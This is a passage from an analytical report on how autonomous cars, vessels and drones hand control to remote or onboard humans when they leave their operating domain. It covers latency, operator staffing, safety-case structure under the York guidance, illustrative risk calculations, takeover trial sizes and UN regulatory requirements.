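The car was right to stop, but the agent's answer led it to drive on. Companies stress that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. That is a good safeguard when an agent suggests a path that runs into a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist, but a poor one when the car has requested help because it cannot identify what it has detected. A car that has stopped for what may be a school bus should probably need two agents to agree before it drives on, since failing to recognize a school bus could kill a child, while mistaking another vehicle for one only delays the car by a minute.

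### What distance adds

A remote driver sees the road and responds to it late because video and commands take time to travel between the car and the driver. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the delays that companies reported. Typical one-way delays range from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for video sent from Motional's cars to its staff. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figure, although it lets its staff drive its cars remotely.

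The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Waymo does not use remote driving, but a remote driver on similar networks would face similar delays. The table shows how far a car travels during the round trip, excluding the driver's reaction time.

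| Speed | 150 ms each way | 250 ms each way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 130 km/h | 10.8 m | 18.1 m |

These delays are short compared with the seconds that even a driver in the car needs to take over. They probably do more harm once the remote operator is steering. Someone who corrects a drift half a second late will tend to overshoot and have to correct again, and a varying delay is even harder to allow for.

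Markey's office treats delay as a serious risk for remote assistance as well, which seems overstated. Staff take seconds to read and answer a question, so an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work, makes little difference. It matters more that the car checks the road again before acting on an answer that may be out of date.

Remote drivers also have less information than a driver in the car. Cameras do not let them feel the car tilting on a kerb or a damaged wheel vibrating, and a person who joins by video has not seen what led to the problem.

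Electrek (2026) counts three crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two crashes, so control passed to someone watching through cameras when a person was already in the car.

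These brief accounts do not establish whether delay, a poor view or error caused the crashes, and little can be inferred about the risk from three crashes without knowing how often staff drive. The speed limit did at least reduce the harm, because a car at 9 mph has about 5% of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph.

### One operator and many vehicles

Remote staff are affordable largely because each one serves many vehicles, whereas a driver in a car looks after only one. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, though not every car is in service at once. This can work because agents answer individual requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool instead of watching the cars continuously.

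All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help, so any staffing calculation has to use invented figures. If each of 3,000 cars makes one request an hour and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, an average of 25 agents will be busy at any moment. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents will usually stay between 15 and 35, and all 70 will almost never be busy by chance alone.

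Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights in a city where 500 of the cars are in service. Each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and sends a help request each time.

| | Ordinary conditions | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Agents needed for the 2,500 cars elsewhere | 21 | 21 |
| Agents needed for the 500 cars in the city | 4 | 100 |
| Agents on duty | 70 | 70 |
| City cars waiting for a free agent | Almost none | About 255 |

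The 49 agents left for the city can answer 98 requests a minute. At any moment about 196 cars are driving, 49 are getting an answer, and the other 255 are stopped at junctions, each waiting more than two and a half minutes for an agent. Pooling the agents helps when requests coincide by chance, but even nearly three times the staff needed on average is too few when the cars all need help for the same reason.

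Something like this happened during a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

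The real cars needed help less often than the hypothetical ones, but a queue still formed. Stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, which criticised SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. An agent might respond to the third car's request when that car still cannot move until someone responds to the first.

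Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, the 49 agents could keep up if the cars asked for help at about four in ten dark signals instead of all of them. Covering the peak by hiring would take 51 more agents, who would have little to do on most days. Zoox's letter describes monitoring how busy its staff are and reducing the number of available robotaxis when staff are overloaded. This keeps the queue from growing but doesn't help a car already stuck in a junction.

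A shared pool is even less suited to remote driving. An agent can answer a question in 30 seconds, but a remote driver who takes a car through two kilometres of roadworks at 30 km/h is busy for four minutes. If ten cars needed a driver within seconds to avoid a crash, the pool would need ten free drivers.

### Remote driving only where the vehicle can stop by itself

Even a company with a driver ready for every vehicle would depend on the connection. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operating domain. The car calls a remote operator, who starts driving it through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and its automation was not designed for the site. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that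 the vehicle behind runs into it.

Brettin and colleagues argue that remote operation at the construction site is either unnecessary or lacks a backup. If the site is inside the automation's domain, the car does not need a remote operator. If the site is outside, nobody can rely on the automation to stop the car safely when the link to the operator fails.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because stopping is usually easier than driving on. A car that cannot find its way between the cones may still be able to detect the workers and stop clear of them. Brettin and colleagues' proposal depends on this difference. They give remote operation its own operating domain, which covers only conditions in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. A separate on-board system, built only for this manoeuvre, would carry it out.

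"Adequate" is an important word in that definition. The paper separates a minimal risk condition from a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk. That distinction underlies the six states in the proposal:

| State | Who is driving | If the link or another essential part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automation inside its domain | The automated system | The vehicle starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |
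| Remote operation inside its domain | The operator, or the automated system with advice | The vehicle starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Minimal risk condition | Nobody | The vehicle has already stopped |
| Automation outside its domain | The automated system | The vehicle enters the undefined state |
| Remote operation outside its domain | The operator, or the automated system with advice | The vehicle enters the undefined state |
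| Undefined state | Nobody reliably | A safe stop is a matter of luck |

A vehicle nearing the edge of its automated domain can make a planned handover to the remote operator or begin stopping while it is still inside. It may also cross the edge without detecting it. At the edge of the remote operator's domain, the operator can return control to the automation if conditions now suit it, or the vehicle can stop. The operator could also deliberately drive past that edge. Brettin and colleagues advise against this, but suggest that it may deserve study for emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

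This fills a gap in the York model, where a person driving outside the automation's domain is in State 4 whether they sit in the car or in an office. Only the remote operator can lose the connection to the car, so the two cases need different assessments.

The paper illustrates the proposal with a highway where the speed limit is 80 km/h. The automation can drive there in dry weather. Remote operation can continue in rain, because the vehicle can still bring itself to a low-risk stop. Neither can operate in snow. An authority might therefore permit the vehicle on that highway in summer but not in winter. If snow fell unexpectedly in summer, the vehicle would stop when the snow began.

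A simpler backup would be for the car to brake in a straight line whenever the link fails. Brettin and others simulated this on an urban road with a human driver following, and found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. Other researchers have proposed that the remote driver always keep a clear corridor ahead that is long enough to brake in, which protects whatever is in front of the car but not the people behind it.

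The proposal is a design argument, and nobody has yet shown that a dedicated stopping system would work on a construction site or in heavy rain. It also removes much of the appeal of remote driving. Companies hope that a remote operator will let them avoid the hardest parts of building a Level 4 vehicle, but Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle able to stop itself this way is in effect Level 4. One of them works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars, so this admission runs against the company's interest. In return, designers no longer have to meet the impossible requirement of proving that a mobile phone network will never fail.

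The central condition seems right, and it answers most of the question for road vehicles. Handing control to a remote operator can be a good way to continue a journey, but the operator cannot be the last safeguard, because the vehicle has to stay safe if the operator becomes unavailable at any moment.

### What the rules require

Germany comes closest to writing this condition into law. An ordinance of July 2025, which Brettin and colleagues summarise, permits remotely driven vehicles on public roads within an operating domain whose definition must cover geography, network coverage, weather, time and traffic. The vehicle must have a function that carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ordinance does not specify its design in detail, so it may allow the straight-line braking that the researchers consider unsafe.

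The British Standards Institution's 2023 guide to remote operation calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving capability on board to carry out a safe manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails. It warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. EU rules for fully automated vehicles avoid the problem, because they don't let remote operators drive.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found in spring 2026 that the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey then announced a bill that his office says would set standards for where remote staff work, how long signals take, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. Those are reasonable subjects, but they omit the most important one, which is what the vehicle must be able to do when nobody answers.

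### A vessel that acts while it waits for its operator

Ships need a different answer, because stopping may be impossible or may add to the danger. It also takes longer for a person to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge*, by Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), cites early experiments on automated inland vessels in which a takeover can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey of merchant ships that suggests it takes minutes. It also cites a study in which operators supervising three vessels performed worse than those supervising one, and having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 affected the outcome.

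The International Maritime Organization's 2024 draft code for autonomous ships requires a ship that leaves its operating envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The operator must be able to take control immediately, and the ship may not change its voyage plan without approval. Christensen and colleagues designed a system for the interval between the alert and the takeover.

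The system uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret a picture and answer in text. When an alert sounds, conventional software identifies the water in one camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else. The model then chooses either a numbered path or holding position, and gives a brief reason that the operator can read. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model fails to answer, or its answer makes no sense, the vessel holds its position.

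A language model is useful here because some hazards depend on what an object means. For example, a flag on a buoy can mean that divers are in the water nearby, but ordinary collision avoidance may treat it as just a small object to steer around.

The researchers tested several models on 40 harbour scenes. Ten scenes showed a diver's flag, ten a person overboard, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene and which was best.

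| Choice of manoeuvre | Acceptable to the raters | Among the raters' best |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |

The model did better than either fixed rule, but its lead is uncertain because there were so few scenes, and almost a third of its choices were not acceptable. It also took about 16 seconds to answer. The models did worst with small cues. Nearly two-thirds of their descriptions of diver's flags fell in the bottom quarter for accuracy, compared with 1.4% for fires. In simulated runs from the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, although in the worst case it ended up 0.9 metres closer. These results do not justify relying on a model where a diver's life is at risk, although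 newer models would probably be faster and more accurate.

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times on a small research vessel in a Norwegian harbour, with a diver's flag on a buoy. They raised the alert by hand, so the trial did not test whether the vessel could detect the problem. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, during which a ship at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres. The vessel then followed the chosen path until an operator on shore took over with a joystick and brought it to the dock. The whole sequence worked, a modest result that showed the system could pass control across a network.

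The joystick transfers control gradually. At first the machine's command counts in full and the operator's at half strength, and the balance then shifts until only the operator's counts. The two have equal weight a third of the way through the shift. The researchers chose this for a smooth transition, and so that the vessel can return to automatic control if the signal drops partway. But if the operator pushes directly against the machine's command in the first moments, the vessel may barely respond. This hardly matters at one knot, but a faster vessel should give the operator full control sooner.

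The same five sessions served as a study of the operator's screen. Operators described their thoughts aloud during the run and answered questions afterwards. They needed a permanent, obvious sign of who was in control. Looking back and forth between the map and the camera picture divided their attention, so they wanted the hazard, its distance and the recommended path drawn on the camera picture. They preferred a few words to a dense explanation, and wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard. These requests suggest that a remote operator has to reconstruct much of what an officer on the bridge would see directly, but five sessions with one scenario cannot show that such a screen makes takeovers safer.

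In this design, the vessel acts cautiously at once and the operator improves on its choice when ready, whereas the usual order is to ask for help first and act only if nobody responds. This suits remote operators well because it makes a slow response tolerable. However, the vessel reached the language model over the internet, so a lost connection can remove both the operator and the model used in their place. The vessel would then hold its position, which is the right default only where waiting is safe. Christensen and colleagues suggest running smaller models on board, which would remove the model's dependence on the connection.

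### When the link fails with everything else

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone blown out to sea, which may be unable to wait or call for help. The wind that takes the drone outside its operating domain can also carry it out of radio range. Handover then doesn't meet the nuclear and process industries' condition that a fallback be independent of the failure.

Suppose the drone can fly at 40 km/h through the air and the wind blowing out to sea rises to 50 km/h. Even if the drone flies straight towards the coast, it drifts out to sea at 10 km/h. If it is two kilometres inside the limit of its radio link, its operator has 12 minutes before the link is lost. That is plenty of time for a handover by the standards of any car, but the operator still could not bring the drone back, because they cannot make it fly faster.

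The operator can still use those minutes, for example to warn the coastguard or direct the drone towards a vessel that could recover it. After that, the drone has to choose for itself whether to descend in search of weaker wind, save its battery in case the wind drops, or come down on the water while nobody is underneath. Its designer has to decide before takeoff how it will make that choice.

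## How a safety case shows that handover is sufficient

After deciding how a system will respond outside its domain, a designer still has to convince others, such as regulators, that the response is safe enough. In the York guidance, Hawkins and colleagues devote one of the eight stages to this task. They set out six activities, numbered 22 to 27, and name the documents each should produce.

One of their examples is a car that can drive itself only on motorways. An accident closes some lanes and forces traffic onto a minor road, where nobody has shown that the car is safe. Suppose its maker wants the car to hand over to its driver before it leaves the motorway.

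| Activity | Documents it produces | What the carmaker would do |
|---|---|---|
| 22. Assess operation outside the domain | Out of Context Analysis Report (GG) | Work out what could go wrong on a minor road, with its pedestrians and oncoming traffic |
| 23. Assure recognition of the boundary | Interpretation of ODM Boundary (HH) and ODM Boundary Assessment Report (II) | Decide how the car will recognise a diversion, and show that it does |
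| 24. Assure transitions | Transition Assessment Report (KK) | Find the ways in which the transfer to the driver could be unsafe |
| 25. Define and validate the strategy | Outside ODM Minimum Risk Strategy (MM) and Outside ODM Strategy Justification Report (NN) | Choose between asking the driver, stopping on the shoulder or some combination, and justify the choice |
| 26. Verify the strategy | Outside ODM Verification Report (OO) | Show that the car does what the strategy requires |
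| 27. Build the argument | Out of Context Operation Assurance Argument (QQ) | Connect the documents to the claim that the car stays safe |

The letters follow the guidance's list of outputs. The text for Activity 25 swaps MM and NN, so a reader who followed it would file the strategy as the justification. The text for Activity 24 labels the transition report LL, which is another document's label.

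### From hazards to a tested strategy

Activity 22 starts from a description (document FF) of the surroundings the system may meet outside its domain. Analysts then look for hazards with established methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through a process asking what would happen if each step came late, went too far or did not happen. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the description cannot be complete, because people can analyse only what they can imagine. For a handover, the description should include the driver, because someone who has been reading for 40 minutes affects what happens on the minor road as much as the oncoming traffic does.

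In Activity 23, the maker considers four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, recognition can go wrong in three ways, which makes twelve combinations to check. Recognition can come too early or too late, it can be mistaken or missing, or the system can keep its conclusion for too short or too long a time. Late recognition while crossing is probably the most dangerous for a handover, since it leaves the driver less time to take over. Mistaken recognition leads to needless handover requests, and drivers who get them learn to ignore the real ones.

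Some boundaries are too complicated to check by testing alone, because tests only sample them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend simulation and analysis as well. They mention a medical imaging system that, because of its training data, can detect tumours only in patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85. A 50-year-old patient is outside its domain, even though some younger and older patients are inside it.

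Activity 24 uses a model of the system's possible states and the conditions for moving between them (JJ), like the four-state model from York. Activity 25 then uses the results of the hazard and transition analyses, along with a statement of which risks the stakeholders will accept (LL). For the diverted car, a sensible strategy would be for the car to ask the driver to take over well before the exit, and to stop on the shoulder if nobody responds.

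Activity 26 can use testing, formal verification or both. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system always has some property, for example that the car never releases the controls before the driver has accepted them. Such a proof can't establish that the driver will accept the controls or steer well afterwards, so the maker also has to run tests with people. The maker has to justify both the number of tests and how closely the test conditions match real use.

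### Claim G7 and its three branches

Hawkins and colleagues lay out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. The top claim, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides into G1, which covers operation inside the domain, and G7, which covers operation outside it. G7 then has three branches:

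- **G7.1:** the system is aware when it is leaving its domain. The evidence is its interpretation of the boundary (HH) and the assessment of how well it recognises it (II).
- **G7.2:** the system carries out a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside the domain. The evidence is the hazard analysis (GG), the justification of the strategy (NN) and the verification report (OO).
- **G7.3:** the system remains safe during every transition across the boundary. The evidence is the transition assessment (KK).

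A handover can undermine any of the three branches. G7.1 fails if the car recognises the diversion too late. The problem is in G7.2 if stopping would have been safer than asking the driver, and in G7.3 if the driver swerves while taking over. The structure is useful because each branch needs its own evidence. A maker with excellent data on how drivers respond to requests, for instance, would still have to show that the car makes the requests in time.

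### How a weak handover could pass

The guidance sets much stricter requirements for the machine than for the human operator. It marks required steps with "shall" and uses notes only for clarification. The five challenges of handover (time, monitoring, competency, unsafe override and authority) all appear in a note, so an engineer could follow every required step without documenting any of them.

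Activity 26 has a similar gap. It calls for evidence that the autonomous system implements the strategy. If the strategy is to ask the driver to take over, a car that always sounds the alarm on time could pass even if half the drivers didn't respond. The diagram's only evidence for transitions is the transition assessment, which is mainly an analysis of what could go wrong. A careful assessor would insist on results from tests with drivers under both G7.2 and G7.3.

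The table of transitions has a related fault. Hawkins and colleagues title it a list of typical unsafe transitions, but they say nine of the twelve should be safe. One of the nine is a handover outside the domain, which they call safe without requiring it to succeed. If nobody has taken the wheel, the car goes from driving badly to having no driver.

The safety case can fix this by splitting the transition into three outcomes: the driver takes over well, takes over badly, or does not respond. Each outcome needs its own evidence and its own response from the car.

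The risk-acceptance step is harder to fix. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. For an autonomous car, engineers make that judgement, while occupants and other road users bear the risk. Under the guidance, engineers should document and communicate the basis for their judgement, which makes the judgement easier to criticise but doesn't give anyone else a say in it.

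This matters for handover because the choice of strategy affects who is in danger. A failed takeover mostly endangers the people in the car and whoever is in front of it, while a stop in a live lane endangers those behind. A maker could also record that the driver has accepted responsibility for taking over and then treat failed takeovers as the driver's risk, which would make Elish's moral crumple zone part of the safety case. Drivers may have agreed to some risk when they bought the car, but the cyclist on the minor road has not. An outside body should therefore set the acceptable level of risk before the engineers compare strategies.

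### Comparing the strategies with numbers

Nobody can call a strategy "minimum risk" without comparing it with the alternatives. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any real car. They give the chance that someone comes to harm each time the car reaches a situation it cannot handle:

- 0.001 after a good takeover
- 0.2 after a failed takeover with no backup
- 0.01 after a failed takeover followed by an automatic stop
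- 0.005 if the car stops at once without asking

Suppose 5% of takeovers fail.

| Strategy | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Handover alone | 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 | about 0.011 |
| Handover with an automatic backup | 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 | about 0.0015 |
| Stop at once | | 0.005 |

Handover alone is about twice as dangerous as stopping, even though 95% of drivers take over well. The other 5% account for more than 90% of its risk. Handover with a backup is safer than either stopping or handover alone.

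If *f* is the share of takeovers that fail, handover alone beats stopping only when:

0.001 + 0.199*f* < 0.005

That requires *f* to be below about 2%. With the backup, the limit rises to about 44%.

The 2% limit depends on how dangerous the stop is. If the car could stop only in a live lane, with a 0.02 chance of harm, handover alone would be better as long as fewer than 9.5% of takeovers failed. If the car could reach a wide shoulder, and the chance of harm were 0.002, the limit would be only 0.5%. A safety case for handover therefore needs good evidence of how dangerous the stop would be, and a maker has an incentive to exaggerate that danger.

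The figure for handover with a backup is too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that the automatic stop follows every failed takeover, even when the driver grabs the wheel and swerves. Suppose that in two of the five failures per hundred, the driver takes over badly and the chance of harm is again 0.2. The total chance of harm rises from about 0.0015 to 0.0053, slightly worse than stopping at once. In this example, asking the driver first is safer than stopping at once only if bad takeovers stay below about 1.9% of all requests.

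One way to reduce that risk is to let the automation take control back. One of the amendments that Canada and others proposed in October 2026 would make the system reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system could also retake full control if the driver was not controlling the vehicle safely. The backup could then correct many bad takeovers. But the car and driver could also steer against each other in a new way, so the maker would have to show that the car is good at telling a dangerous swerve from a necessary one.

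### How many takeovers a trial needs

To rely on handover alone in this example, the maker has to show that fewer than 2% of takeovers fail. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent takeovers all succeed is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To meet the usual standard of 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that this chance is at most 5% when *f* is 2%. The maker therefore needs 149 takeovers without a failure.

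Even a good design will sometimes fail, so requiring a flawless record is harsh. The maker can instead plan a larger trial that allows one or two failures.

| Failures allowed | Takeovers needed | Chance that a design with a true failure rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |

Even a design with half the permitted failure rate would therefore fail these trials more than half the time. To have a good chance of passing, a maker needs a much larger trial or a design with a failure rate far below the limit.

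Most published experiments are far smaller. The 129 studies of takeover time collected by Zhang and colleagues averaged about 35 participants. If all 35 took over successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. Such studies can show that holding a phone slows people down, as most were designed to do, but they are too small to show that failures are rare.

The takeovers also have to be independent, which usually requires a different driver for each. If 15 people each take over ten times, the 150 results are not independent, because people respond faster the second time and one sleepy participant could account for every failure. The participants should resemble the customers, including those who are old, are tired or have not seen a takeover request for months. A maker who wants the same confidence for night, rain and heavy traffic separately needs about 149 flawless takeovers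 in each.

The definition of failure matters as much as the number of drivers. The trial should count a takeover as failed if the driver did not reach stable control in time, or took control and then created a new danger. The results must also include drivers who never responded, because the trial is meant to detect those failures.

An automatic backup reduces this burden less than one might expect. If every failure led to a safe stop, six successful takeovers would be enough to show that the failure rate is below 44%. But the maker also has to show that the rate of bad takeovers is below about 1.9%, which requires testing nearly 160 drivers without seeing one. Preventing bad takeovers from defeating the backup would reduce the testing most. The maker would still have to prove that the automatic stop works, but it can repeat that test thousands of times without the boredom and anticipation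 that affect human drivers.

### Human reliability analysis

When trials would be too large or too dangerous, safety engineers may use human reliability analysis, a method developed largely in the nuclear industry, to estimate how often people will fail. An analyst breaks the task into steps, estimates the chance of an error at each and combines the estimates. If drivers miss the takeover request 1% of the time, misunderstand the situation 2% of the time and steer wrongly 2% of the time, just under 5% of takeovers fail.

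A widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst starts with a standard error rate for the type of task. For a routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill, the rate is 0.02. The analyst then raises it for each condition that makes errors more likely. A shortage of time can multiply the rate by up to 11, and unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation by up to 17. Because a condition may apply only partly, the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect to include:

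multiplier used = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

If an analyst gives the shortage of time 20% of its full effect and unfamiliarity 10%, the multipliers are 3 and 2.6, and the estimated failure rate is 0.02 × 3 × 2.6, or about 16%. Another analyst who halved both proportions would get about 7%. Both estimates are well above the 2% limit, which equals the standard rate before any adjustment for difficulty. A 2% failure rate would also mean a risk reduction factor of 50, five times what many process engineers will claim for an operator responding to an alarm.

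The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, although the analysts agreed on the task, the method and the relevant conditions. Analysts' estimates are known to vary in this way. An international study that began in the 2000s compared several methods' predictions with the performance of real crews in a nuclear control-room simulator at Halden, Norway, and the predictions varied considerably between methods and between teams of analysts.

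The uncertainty is greater for cars because the standard rates assume that somebody is trying to do the task. A plant operator on shift is normally awake, trained and expecting to deal with alarms. A driver who has fallen asleep isn't attempting any of the steps, and multiplying a base rate represents this poorly. The analyst should estimate the chance that the driver is unavailable separately, preferably from monitoring data.

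The analyst also cannot assume that two people fail independently, because the same confusing display or late warning may mislead them both. Suppose a remote operator is meant to step in when the driver fails, and each fails 5% of the time alone. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of cases. THERP, an older method from the nuclear industry, has a formula for moderate dependence that raises the second person's failure rate to about 19% once the first has failed. Both then fail in about 0.9% of cases, nearly four times the estimate that assumes independence.

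Human reliability analysis is most useful for deciding what to fix and what to test. In the HEART example, giving drivers enough time would cut the estimate to a third, and practice would cut it by more than half. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the 16% estimate. Using such an estimate to choose the hardest conditions for a trial would strengthen a safety case, but relying on it to show that handover is barely good enough would leave the case weak.

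### What evidence the UN rules ask for

The UN rules of June 2026 also centre on a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system that covers the automated system's whole life, and their test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

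Neither "unreasonable" nor the York guidance's "sufficiently safe" has a numerical definition, and the York guidance assumes that somebody has defined its term. Under the UN's draft guidance, in a July 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers should explain how they apply that concept. This standard is reasonable for automated driving but awkward for a handover, because a person who is generally competent and careful may still perform badly ten seconds after looking up from a film.

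Manufacturers must test the fallback response, and the guidance has to explain how much testing is sufficient. On 30 April 2026 the European Commission proposed simplifying this explanation so that "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests. The Commission would encourage manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the new text drops references to user numbers and to statistical methods for judging sample size.

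When the fallback depends on a person, the proposal removes the most important part of the explanation. A hundred scenarios with five drivers would cover many kinds of road but very few kinds of people. A maker could explain in detail why it chose the scenarios and still not know whether 1% or 20% of customers would fail to take over.

The change removes statistics from one explanation, but it is less alarming because another proposal the Commission made that day addresses statistical significance. That proposal concerns the paragraph on whether test participants are representative. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it encourages manufacturers to provide calculations that explain their choice of participant numbers and the assumptions behind them. An assessor can therefore still ask for the calculation when a manufacturer tests its fallback with people. But the guidance only encourages manufacturers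 to provide the calculation, and it cannot create new obligations.

Another proposal deals with coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent what the system may encounter. It lists the operating environment, the system's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. It does not list the driver's condition, but a manufacturer could include this in the scenarios by testing the same diversion with drivers who are alert, reading or drowsy.

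Other parts of the UN approach suit handover better. Assessors may run their own confirmatory tests, including in simulation, at the boundary of the domain and outside it, where the need for handover tends to arise. If the system is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show how it has dealt with that cause before approval. An amendment proposed in June and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool.

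Some requirements may have no matching test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in October 2026 that parts of Regulation 185 impose duties that the section on assessment does not specifically cover. The UK asked whether to align that section with the duties, simplify it or remove it. Aligning it would be best, because otherwise two authorities could demand quite different evidence for the same duty and still recognise each other's approvals.

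The guidance is still a draft. The UN's working party on automated vehicles asked for it to go to the World Forum for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A reference to sample size could still be restored to the explanation of fallback tests, at least for features that rely on a fallback user.

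The York guidance gives a clear structure for the argument but little help with evidence about people. The UN rules call for testing with representative users and for monitoring after approval, but leave manufacturers to decide how to combine the evidence into an argument. A manufacturer could use York's claim G7 to organise the case and the UN's paragraph on representative users to decide what evidence belongs under G7.3.

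### The nuclear glovebox

Few published cases show how the York process works in practice. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Britain's nuclear industry. A glovebox is a sealed container in which operators handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. The team imagined adding AI to a real glovebox with two robot arms, so that it could identify, cut, clean and package radioactive samples. They called their safety case a "strawman", meaning a trial version for regulators and engineers to criticise.

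The project was about 40% complete and had finished only the first two York stages, which define the operating context and identify hazardous scenarios. It had not reached the stage on operation outside the domain, so it does not test claim G7 or provide evidence about handover. Two people who wrote the York guidance also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent review. The paper is still useful for judging how much work such a case takes.

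Mulvana and colleagues expect the process to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first. Even in a sealed glovebox with controlled pressure, humidity and lighting, there were so many possible tasks that the team narrowed its work to four, including grasping an object and preparing to cut a sample. In one hazardous scenario, an arm carried an object into its own mounting frame, which could break the glovebox's containment. The team therefore required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame.

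Driving on a motorway involves far more variables than working in a glovebox, and the driver adds others. If analysts could not cover every glovebox task with the project's resources, a carmaker is unlikely to cover every combination of road, weather, fault and driver. This is another reason to prefer a fallback that works in many situations, such as slowing down and stopping, to one that needs separate evidence for each.

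The team also found that the guidance requires engineers to validate the output of each stage but doesn't explain how. The team relied on peer review, not a systematic method, to decide whether its analysis of the AI's decisions was complete. If the reviewers of a handover are all engineers, they could easily overlook how a tired customer would misread the alarm. Mulvana and colleagues suggest a panel of independent assessors that includes representatives of customers and regulators. The panel could also help with the risk-acceptance problem if it included people who would bear the risk.

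In a significant number of cases, simple pre-programmed behaviour could have replaced the AI's decisions. Such behaviour can also serve as a fallback. An arm that meets something unexpected could probably stop and hold still in most cases, giving an operator plenty of time to decide what to do. Exceptions, such as a half-finished cut, would need their own analysis.

Relying on quick human help would also defeat much of the project's purpose. Trained glovebox operators are expensive and in short supply, which is part of the reason for automating the work. The shortage would remain if the safety case required an operator to be ready at every box.

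Mulvana and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot apply the process once they have built the system or settled its hardware, because the design depends on the analysis. A carmaker that discovers during Activity 25 that handover alone is not safe enough may need to add a second braking circuit or rear sensors. If the car is already in production, the carmaker will be tempted to look for a more favourable estimate of how well drivers take over instead.

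### When in-service data should reopen the case

A safety case made before launch relies on predictions about customers, and the first years of service will show whether they were right. The York guidance does not cover safety management in operation, although its top claim covers the system's whole operational life. The UN rules fill part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report on their performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed going further in October 2026 by explicitly linking in-service findings to corrective action and a review of the approval.

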